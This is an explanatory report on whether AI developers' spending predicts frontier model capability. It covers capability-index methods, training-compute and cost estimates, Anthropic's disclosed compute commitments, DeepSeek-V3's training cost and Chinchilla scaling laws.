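# Does capital spending predict frontier AI progress? Budgets, efficiency and capability gains

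## What would it mean for spending to predict AI progress?

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models at a given date. A handful of companies build them, using a great deal of compute, meaning computing work or the capacity to do it. Compute costs money because it requires specialised chips, data centres to house them and electricity to run them. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), the largest cloud companies were on track for nearly $700 billion of capital expenditure (money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) in 2026.

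The models have improved quickly over the same years. The research nonprofit Epoch AI tracks them with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many standard tests, called benchmarks, into a single score. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores about 126. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores about 162. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Spending rose sharply as the models improved, which suggests that it caused the progress.

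Comparing companies casts some doubt on that conclusion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute that five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the most, equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s (a widely used AI chip). Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. Yet in August 2026 Anthropic's best model roughly tied with OpenAI's at the top of the index and scored five points above Google's best, a gap equal to four or five months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. Moonshot, a Chinese developer outside the five, had a model level with Google's.

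### Three claims about money and progress

"Spending predicts progress" can mean several different things, and arguments about it often slide from one to another.

The *trend claim* is that the frontier advances as total spending grows. Testing it requires records over time of spending or compute, and of the best models' capability on a common scale. Both have risen, but so has nearly everything else in the field, including the number of researchers, the volume of data and the stock of known methods, so any two of these will correlate. The index's frontier rose by only 6 points a year for ordinary language models and by 14 after the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The faster pace coincided with a new method, but reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, so the change does not cleanly separate the effect of new methods from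 that of spending.

The *ranking claim* is that at any given date the bigger spender has the better model. Testing it requires comparing developers, with some allowance for delay, since chips that a company orders this year may train next year's models. Five developers are a very small sample. A better model can also lead to higher spending, because a company with a popular model can more easily pay for more chips. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic has moved to secure more compute in response to demand for its models, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* says that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, against threefold for OpenAI. If Anthropic one day has both the largest budget and the best model, it will matter which came first.

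The *causal claim* is that an extra dollar produces a gain that would not otherwise have happened. Testing it requires comparing different budgets with the same methods, staff and data. Nobody can rerun a company with twice the budget, so the nearest substitute is the kind of experiment behind "scaling laws", in which researchers train a series of models the same way with different amounts of compute.

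Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose developer A has five units of compute and developer B has two, but B's methods get four times as much out of each unit. B then has the equivalent of eight units to A's five and leads on a smaller budget, so the ranking claim fails. The causal claim still holds, since either developer would build a better model with more compute. If both double their budgets every year, the trend claim holds too. Even a perfect match between budgets and model quality would be weak evidence for the causal claim if investors simply back whoever is ahead. In 2024 Epoch AI called compute "the best predictor of broad AI capabilities we have". That may be true of the long trend even if compute is a poor way to pick next year's leader.

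### From dollars to a place in the ranking

A budget affects a ranking of models only through a series of steps, and something can go wrong at every one of them.

Capital spending buys chips and power, but a year's spending can be a poor guide to the compute available in that year. As Axios points out, part of the cloud companies' spending goes on data-centre leases and power contracts for future capacity.

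Chips and power then provide FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. The weak point is that companies also use chips for other work, much of it inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than to the final training runs that produce released models. A company can therefore double its chips to serve twice as many customers without training a larger model.

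The next step, from FLOP to effective compute, accounts for algorithmic progress, meaning the better methods and data that let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so a technique that halves the compute needed for a given result doubles effective compute. Because developers' methods differ, comparisons of raw FLOP can mislead. A table from Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and OpenAI's GPT-5, from a month later, at 6.6 × 10²⁵, less than a seventh as much. GPT-5 scores 150 and Grok 4 scores 147. Epoch AI labels both compute figures speculative and the error ranges of the two scores overlap, so the example does not prove that GPT-5 is better, but it is hard to believe that seven times the compute gave xAI a clear lead.

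Developers have to turn effective compute into a trained model, and a training run can fail. A flaw in the data or an unstable run can waste weeks of work on thousands of chips.

Somebody then has to measure what the model can do. Developers can tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks, in which case its score overstates its ability.

Finally, the scores are turned into ranks, and the usual problem is that the scores are too close. In the data that Epoch AI used in September 2026, Claude Fable 5 has 162.5 points, with a 90% range from 159.3 to 165.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.7, with a range from 159.0 to 164.9. The other Epoch AI table reverses the order, with GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 at 161.0. A lead of 0.8 points equals about three weeks of progress at the frontier's recent pace, but it is enough to put one model a full place above the other.

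### Counting training compute

Few developers publish the training compute of their best models, so most figures are estimates. For language models a simple rule gives a good approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Tokens are the words and fragments of words that make up its training text. The six is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

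OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 model, on about 300 billion tokens. The model had 175 billion parameters, according to Our World in Data. At six FLOP per parameter per token, training took about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI's database lists 3.1 × 10²³.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count when estimating training compute. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token. Using the total in the rule would overstate the model's training compute more than tenfold.

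The rule also leaves out work done after a model's initial training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after that training, including letting the model use more compute while it answers. Two models with the same figure for initial training may therefore have cost quite different amounts to develop and run.

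When Epoch AI doesn't know a model's parameter count or the number of training tokens, it estimates training compute from other evidence, such as the training time and chips used, or the cost of training. In some cases it works backwards from the model's benchmark results, as Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* explains. Estimates of this last kind rely on the assumption that compute predicts capability, so any test of that relationship should exclude them.

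### How a capability index works

A single benchmark can distinguish between models only for a while, because early models all score near zero on a hard test and the best models all score near 100% a few years later. Models from different years often have no tests in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to combine the tests into one scale, which became the basis of the ECI. Its authors work at Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind, which funded the research and whose models are among those on the scale.

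The method resembles the one that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model gets one number for its ability, C. Each benchmark gets two: a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. A logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S, connects them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model's expected score on a benchmark is 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how fast the score changes with ability around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4: WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, with a slope of 0.21. A model with an ability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At 150, it should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of ability on WeirdML but only about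 13 on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI distinguishes more clearly between models of similar ability, but over a narrower range.

Ho and colleagues used a computer to search for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. If some models have results on both an old benchmark and a new one, those results show how much harder the new one is. The researchers can then place models with results on only one of the two on the same scale.

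Adding ten points to every ability and every difficulty would not change the formula's predictions, so Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between scores are therefore meaningful, and a score of 150 does not mean "15% better than 130". Epoch AI notes that when it launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of task a model could complete, measured in human working time. In November 2026 it moved the index to a Bayesian method, which gives better-founded error ranges, so scores from before then may have shifted a little.

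The index's calculation uses no information about release date, developer or compute. This is its most useful property for studying spending, because if scores rise with compute, that result is not built into the method.

The index assumes that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues say this is false and adopt it for simplicity. The assumption still works fairly well, since the fitted numbers account for about 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The errors differ by developer and type of task. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves interpreting images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A developer that concentrates on one kind of work can therefore have the best model for that work without having the highest score on the index.

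The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the more basic objection that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size, in the way that a degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature. This matters most for claims about speed. The claim that the frontier "accelerated" from 6 points a year to 14 depends on a point at 125 meaning the same as a point at 155. Claims about order are safer, because stretching part of the scale does not change which model ranks higher.

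### The growth of training compute since 2010

The best long record for the trend claim is Epoch AI's database of notable models. A model counts as notable if it set a record on a recognised test, drew wide attention from researchers, reached many users or had historical importance. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of these models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, doubling about every six months. The regression published with that figure gives 4.7, from 428 models, and Our World in Data gave 4.3 in December 2026. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis found that growth among the ten largest models of the day had slowed to about 4.2-fold a year after 2018.

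Most of the growth came from higher spending, and a smaller part came from better chips. Developers bought more chips and also ran them for longer. Epoch AI estimates that training time for the leading language models has risen by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and that longer runs account for about a third of the increase in scale since 2018. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and the leading developers were on course to reach that length around 2027, so this source of growth may soon run out. Further growth would then have to come from more chips or better ones.

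At 4.4-fold a year, compute grows by a factor of billions in fifteen years. A sevenfold difference in efficiency between two developers is tiny compared with that growth, but it can decide which of them leads at a given time. So the trend claim can be right even if the ranking claim is wrong.

Our World in Data reports that the highest estimate of training compute so far is about 940 septillion (9.4 × 10²⁶) FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. That is about 3,000 times the figure for GPT-3 but less than twice the estimate for Grok 4, the largest known training run in 2025. The known record therefore grew far more slowly in the fourteen months between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra than it did over the long term.

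That may not be a slowdown, because about half of the notable models have no compute figure, and many of those are among the newest leaders. The seven highest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. None is for an Anthropic model, although Anthropic's models were at or near the top of the capability index throughout the summer of 2026. The public record does not show whether Anthropic trained its models with less compute or only disclosed less about them.

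## What does a reported AI budget contain?

Developers disclose more about their money than about their training compute, partly because companies that sell shares to the public must publish accounts. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, appeared on 26 October and disclosed much of the company's compute costs. But news reports use the word "spending" for four different amounts.

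One type of figure in reported AI budgets is capital expenditure, of which Amazon planned about $220 billion for 2026. Another is a contractual commitment, which is a promise to pay for capacity in future. Anthropic had made about $900 billion of these commitments by November 2026. Compute expense is the cost of the computing a company used in a quarter or a year, and Anthropic's was $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. The cost of a final training run covers only that run's chip time. A rough calculation puts this cost at between $1 billion and $5 billion for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

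### Capital expenditure and who uses the chips

Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital expenditure for the year, Alphabet (Google's parent) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The plans total about $740 billion, somewhat more than Axios's figure. The same four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, so they planned an increase of about 80%. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for February 2026, before most of that increase, put the large cloud companies' capital expenditure at four times its level when OpenAI released GPT-4.

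These totals are a poor measure of what anyone spends on frontier AI. Amazon's, for example, includes warehouses. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The range is wide because the companies disclose different things. OpenAI has published the electrical capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI converts into an equivalent number of chips, and much is known about xAI's big sites, but the estimate for Anthropic is less certain.

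The remaining 70–80% includes chips that Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab used, chips that ran their parent companies' other products, and chips that ordinary cloud customers rented. Epoch AI points out that Google and Meta do not give their frontier labs all of their chips. Only part of Alphabet's $205 billion is therefore Google DeepMind's budget, and nobody outside the company knows how much.

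Capital expenditure understates the AI spending of a developer that rents its chips. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment and $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, about eighteen times as much. A ranking of developers by capital expenditure would make Anthropic look like a minor company. Adding Amazon's capital expenditure to Anthropic's compute expense would count some chips twice, once when Amazon bought them and again when Anthropic paid to use them.

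### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic left the total of its commitments blank in the October prospectus, so journalists added up the parts. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gave one figure for cloud purchases and a larger one that included chip leases. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reached a total between those two, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gave the highest total of the three articles. Anthropic supplied its own total a week later. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the figure from the 2 November amendment, and *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the 10 November update.

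| Total | Source | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $265.6 billion | Global Data Center Hub | Fixed or minimum purchases, as of 30 June 2026 |
| $321.4 billion | Global Data Center Hub | Leases signed by 30 June that had not yet started |
| At least $475 billion | Kahn | Cloud computing purchases, some of which Anthropic can cancel |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of agreements, plus an estimate of $125–150 billion for later capacity on Google's chips |
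| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | Cloud purchases plus leases of chips |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz | Compute commitments as a whole, in round figures |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after 30 September |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | Purchase and lease obligations, as updated on 10 November |

Several of these measures overlap, so adding the rows together would count some contracts more than once.

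The totals also mix firm promises with looser ones. Kahn's $475 billion includes "at least" $389.9 billion for Amazon, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, sets out the terms of those contracts. Anthropic must pay $110.0 billion to Amazon, about $114.5 billion to Google and $44.9 billion to Microsoft even if it uses less capacity than it expected. It agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion, but after initial periods that end in early 2027 either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. The four amounts add up to exactly $389.9 billion, so the "at least" treats SpaceX's maximum as a minimum. Without SpaceX the firm minimum for this group was $269.4 billion in October. (Anthropic raised the Google figure to $121.3 billion in November.)

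Forlini's range includes a $125–150 billion estimate that Anthropic left out of its own table of commitments because the payments depend on how much capacity arrives and at what price. Forlini also dates the other $417 billion to 31 December 2025. That is hard to reconcile with Global Data Center Hub's figures for the same date of $54.6 billion in purchase commitments and $50.2 billion in leases yet to start.

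Even Anthropic's own total includes spending that may never happen. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion either depends on conditions not yet met, such as a supplier finding finance or a site, or comes from contracts that a party can end. For example, Lambda, a smaller cloud company, has $34.9 billion of business with Anthropic that lapses if Lambda fails to secure the lease on a building.

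Anthropic's compute expense was $5.6 billion in the second quarter. At that rate, the company would take about forty years to spend $900.9 billion. The figures are compatible because some contracts run for twenty years and Anthropic expects to use much more compute than it does now. It expects to pay $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, less than 8% of the total, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. Very little of the $900.9 billion was therefore for the models Anthropic was selling when it published the number.

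Some of the money also returns to the companies that invested it. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in 2026 and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more if certain conditions are met. Amazon offered Anthropic up to $15 billion in stages as the two companies reach targets for computing capacity. Counting both these investments and Anthropic's payments to Google and Amazon will overstate the resources behind Anthropic's models.

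### What a quarter's compute expense measures

Compute expense comes closest to measuring how much computing a developer used in a given period, but it also depends on price. Cape Fear Advisors report that Anthropic's compute expense rose by 77% in the third quarter of 2026, to $9.9 billion. Of that, $5.0 billion went on compute rented at short notice, at what Anthropic called a significantly higher price than it pays under multi-year contracts.

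Anthropic did not publish the difference in price. If short-term compute cost 50% more, and Anthropic had bought none of it in the second quarter, about $1.7 billion of the $5.0 billion would have been the premium, and the amount of compute would have grown by about 47% rather than 77%.

A developer's reported compute expense also depends on how it accounts for sales through cloud companies, which sell some developers' models inside their own products. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes two approaches. Anthropic books all of the revenue from these sales and pays for the compute. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the compute. Two developers whose models get equal use could therefore report quite different compute expenses. Epoch AI follows each company's own treatment in calculating how much compute developers use, and estimates that the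 choice of treatment could change the results by about 10–25%.

A larger difficulty is that compute expense covers inference as well as research. Knowing what a company spent on making better models requires the research part, which few companies publish.

### How much research compute goes into final runs

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their research compute spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) used those disclosures to estimate how much of the money went into released models. They compared the results with an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI.

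The analysis matches each period of spending with the models released one quarter later, because a company pays for most of a model's development months before releasing it. It therefore matches GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, with the company's spending in 2024.

| Developer | Research compute spending | Period of spending | Release dates of models counted | Share spent on final runs |
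|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | April 2024 – March 2025 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | October 2024 – September 2025 | January – December 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | July 2024 – June 2025 | October 2024 – September 2025 | 12.3% |

The rest went on experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training material that models generate), basic research and models that the companies never released.

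Denain and Wu started from Epoch AI's estimates of each model's training compute and converted them into money:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The expression in brackets is the number of operations one chip performs in an hour. Peak FLOP per second is the chip's theoretical top speed, which is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ for Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed that a training run achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, and Denain and Wu assumed utilisation of 15–35% for most training. Utilisation is lower in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. Denain and Wu give a range of 5–20% for it in the body of the study but 1–10% in the appendix, and this discrepancy could change the estimated cost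 of any model that had a lot of such training. They assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

To see how far these uncertainties could move the result, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values. Each repetition used the same utilisation and price for all the models, since they assumed that both depend mainly on the market and the period. This widens the error range, because an overestimate for one model cannot cancel an underestimate for another.

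The biggest uncertainty is the cost of Hailuo 02, MiniMax's video model. Denain and Wu estimate that its final run cost $18 million (90% range $5–51 million), about 40% of their total for MiniMax's final runs. If they leave out the whole Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls from 22.6% to 12.2% (90% range 6.4–23.5%). The 12.2% is too low, because they could not remove the experiments behind Hailuo from the research total. Still, the apparent difference between MiniMax and the other two depends heavily on one poorly documented model.

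Z.ai's share is probably too high because its research total includes fees to outside compute providers but not the cost of hardware it owns. All three shares are also of spending, and final runs would make up a larger share of FLOP because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to devote a larger share of their research compute to final runs, because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip some experiments. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies with such wide error ranges are too little evidence to decide the question. The evidence that final runs are a minority of the cost is much stronger. If the three shares are about right, a developer's research compute costs between four and ten times as much as its final runs.

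The same formula puts the cost of GPT-6 Astra's 2026 run, which used an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, at about $1.1 billion with high utilisation and cheap chips, and about $5.3 billion with low utilisation and expensive ones. OpenAI probably used newer chips that perform more operations per dollar than an H800, so the lower end is more plausible.

### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

Many people have taken the cost of one final run for the cost of developing a model. The usual example is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek put the training at 2.788 million hours on H800 chips and assumed that an hour's rental costs $2:

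2.788 million chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million chip-hours is credible. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule for estimating training compute gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster than the usual 16-bit ones, and Denain and Wu use a peak of 1.513 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for such training. A chip running constantly at that peak would need about 603,000 hours, so DeepSeek's figure implies a utilisation of about 22%, well within the range of 15–35%. Using the slower 16-bit peak gives 33%, which is also within the range.

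The formula can also estimate the cost without DeepSeek's own count of hours. With Denain and Wu's full ranges for utilisation and price, the estimate is between $2.6 million and $12 million. DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million is well within that range, so there is no need to suppose that the company hid part of the run.

The sum is correct but leaves out several costs. DeepSeek stated in the report that it excluded earlier research and trial runs on the model's design, methods and data, and the sum also omits salaries. Because the calculation uses a rental price, it does not show the cost of buying the chips. DeepSeek trained the model on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which would take about 57 days to supply 2.788 million hours. At an assumed $30,000 each, those chips would cost about $61 million, eleven times the published figure, although their owner could use them for years afterwards.

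Outside estimates of the total vary because they cover different things. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggested in January 2025 that the experiments behind the model's initial training had probably used two to four times as much compute as the reported run. At $2 an hour, the compute for those experiments would be worth $11–22 million. If DeepSeek resembled the other developers that Denain and Wu studied, and had released nothing else, the shares they found would imply $25–58 million for its research compute. *DeepSeek Debates* (2025), by the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers the whole company and estimates that its servers had cost about $1.6 billion and would cost a further $944 million to run.

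These estimates are compatible with the $5.6 million figure. A company that already had DeepSeek's training method, code and engineers could have rented the chips to train DeepSeek-V3 for about that much, but one that had to develop the method would have needed tens of millions of dollars for compute, plus researchers' salaries. SemiAnalysis' figure covers a fleet of chips that also served customers and trained other models, so it is higher than the cost of DeepSeek-V3 alone.

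The choice of figure matters most when comparing companies. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, about 900 times DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million. Most of that difference arises because the DeepSeek figure covers only a final training run, while the OpenAI figure covers the company's entire research effort. OpenAI spent about $480 million of the $5 billion on final runs for several models, which is still 86 times DeepSeek's figure. DeepSeek's efficient methods explain part of the remaining gap.

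### Prices, depreciation and delays

The reported cost of the same computing depends on the hourly price used. DeepSeek's 2.788 million chip-hours would cost $4.2 million at $1.50 an hour and $8.4 million at $3.00. Chips also improve, so the same number of chips or dollars can represent different amounts of computing power in different years. Epoch AI found that the number of TPUs shipped by Broadcom, which makes these AI chips with Google, rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing power doubled, because the newer chips were more powerful.

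Depreciation spreads the cost of an asset over the years it is expected to last. If a cloud company pays $10 billion for chips that it expects to last five years, it reports $10 billion of capital expenditure in the first year and none in the next four, but deducts $2 billion from its profit in each of the five. A developer that rents the chips for those five years pays every year, at a price that includes the owner's profit. Comparing the owner's capital expenditure on the chips with the developer's rent would therefore show the owner spending far more in the first year and nothing after that.

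The owner also has to estimate how long the chips will last, and companies' estimates differ. Starting in January 2025, Amazon cut the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five, while Meta raised its estimate for some of its servers to five and a half. For $10 billion of equipment, shortening the expected life from six years to five raises the annual depreciation charge from about $1.7 billion to $2 billion, even if the company buys no new equipment.

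Capacity also takes time to open. Anthropic arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to Global Data Center Hub, and the leases it had signed but not started by June 2026 begin between 2026 and 2028. EconoTimes' *Banks Announce $63 Billion Financing Arrangement for Anthropic* (2026) describes a plan, announced in October 2026, for a newly created company to raise the money for chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic, with the first deliveries in 2027. That money cannot have helped any model Anthropic released in 2026. Anthropic also warned investors that contracted capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" if its suppliers lose access to finance.

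When comparing spending with model quality, the delay to allow for depends on which spending figure is used. Denain and Wu allowed one quarter between research compute spending and a model's release. For capital expenditure and commitments, the gap is more likely to be a year or more, because training can't start until the data centre is built.

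## How much capability does extra compute buy?

Developers expect compute to improve their models largely because of scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's quality to the resources used to train it. The experiments behind these laws change little besides the training budget, so they are the best available evidence that more compute causes models to improve. That evidence is strongest for loss, a measure of prediction error, and much weaker for the tasks that users care about.

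### The Chinchilla formula

In pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Loss measures how badly it does this. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A perfect loss would be zero, but no model can reach it because text is partly unpredictable.

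Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to their losses:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training. A and B set how large those two terms are, while the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

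The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in one of the original charts and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed, and that rounding had made the errors worse. Their corrected version is:

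L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

The correction also brought the estimate of the best number of training tokens per parameter for a given budget into line with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods. The old constants gave about 70, while the new constants and the other two methods give about 20.

Hoffmann and colleagues used that ratio for their largest model, Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives it a loss of 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752, or 1.974. More compute can reduce only the last two terms, which total 0.157.

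Now suppose the compute budget rises tenfold. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the best plan is to multiply both N and D by roughly the square root of ten, or 3.16. The model then has 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion training tokens, and the last two terms fall to 0.0546 and 0.0494. The reducible loss is down by 34%, but the total is down by only 2.7%. The probability that the model typically gives to the right token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%. (The original constants would have put the fall in reducible loss at 30%.)

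| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.157 | 1.974 |
| 10 | 0.104 | 1.921 |
| 100 | 0.069 | 1.886 |
| 1,000 | 0.046 | 1.863 |

At a constant price per FLOP, each row costs ten times as much as the one above it and removes a third of the remaining reducible loss. Halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute. An extra $100 million would cut it by about 12% for a developer spending $100 million on training, but by only 0.2% for one spending $10 billion. Steady progress therefore requires budgets that keep multiplying. It is also hard to secure a lead with a large budget, because a developer with half the leader's compute and equally good methods would have a reducible loss only 13% higher.

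Capability also depends on how a developer divides compute between model size and training text. Before Chinchilla, most large models had too many parameters for the amount of text they trained on. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. With fewer parameters and more training text, Chinchilla used about the same compute and scored 67.5% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. According to the corrected formula, a model with a better balance of parameters and text could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

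Researchers are still refining the Chinchilla formula. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a newer formula on several collections of training runs. On the largest set of results from one collection, the Chinchilla formula accounts for 99.5% of the variation in loss and the newer formula for 99.8%. The newer formula's errors are about a third as large in extrapolations to models with more parameters, but the two are almost equally inaccurate on the most distant predictions. A good fit on small models is therefore weaker evidence about a run thousands of times larger.

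### From loss to task scores

A benchmark score can change quite differently from loss. Suppose a maths problem takes 20 steps and a single mistake spoils the answer. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves 12% of these problems. At 95% per step it solves 36%, and at 99% it solves 82%. As accuracy per step improves steadily, the score stays low for a long time and then rises rapidly, so someone who saw only the early scores might conclude that more compute was useless.

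Loss is also an average over all kinds of text. Very little of that text is about organic chemistry, for example, so a model can get much better at it with hardly any effect on its loss. Two developers with different data can reach the same loss but get quite different chemistry scores. Training after pretraining can raise those scores further without more pretraining compute.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) studied the link between compute and benchmark scores using results from about 100 public models, without training new ones. A few underlying factors accounted for most of the differences in scores. Within a model family, capability rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute, but families differed in how much capability they got from the same compute.

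Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked how high a score developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. They combined about 5,000 existing sets of results with their own tests of 2,400 more open-weight models. At each level of compute they estimated the score that 98% of models do not exceed, which keeps a few freak results from setting the limit. They described that limit with an S-shaped curve:

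attainable score = y₀ + h / (1 + e^(−(a + b × log₁₀ C)))

C is pretraining compute, y₀ is the score at very low compute, and h is the most that compute can add to that score. The values of a and b set the curve's position and steepness. Each tenfold increase in compute moves a model the same distance along the horizontal axis, but it raises the score much more in the steep middle of the curve than at either end.

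| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Did the curve hold for newer models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 83% | Mostly |
| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 70% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge in many subjects | 56% | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% | No |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Yes |

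The last column comes from a test of whether the curves held for newer models. Zhang and colleagues divided the models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted curves to one period and checked them against the next. On the four stable benchmarks, the share of newer models above the old curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 2%. On MATH, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, too many newer models were above the curve. When they tested models released up to March 2026, MATH was again the main exception, and most of the improvement was among models with a lot of compute.

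The results differ when the number of parameters is fixed instead of the compute. Between the earliest and latest models in the data, the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on MATH and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. The rise on MMLU-Pro is consistent with the stable curve because developers now train small models on far more text, which raises their compute without adding parameters.

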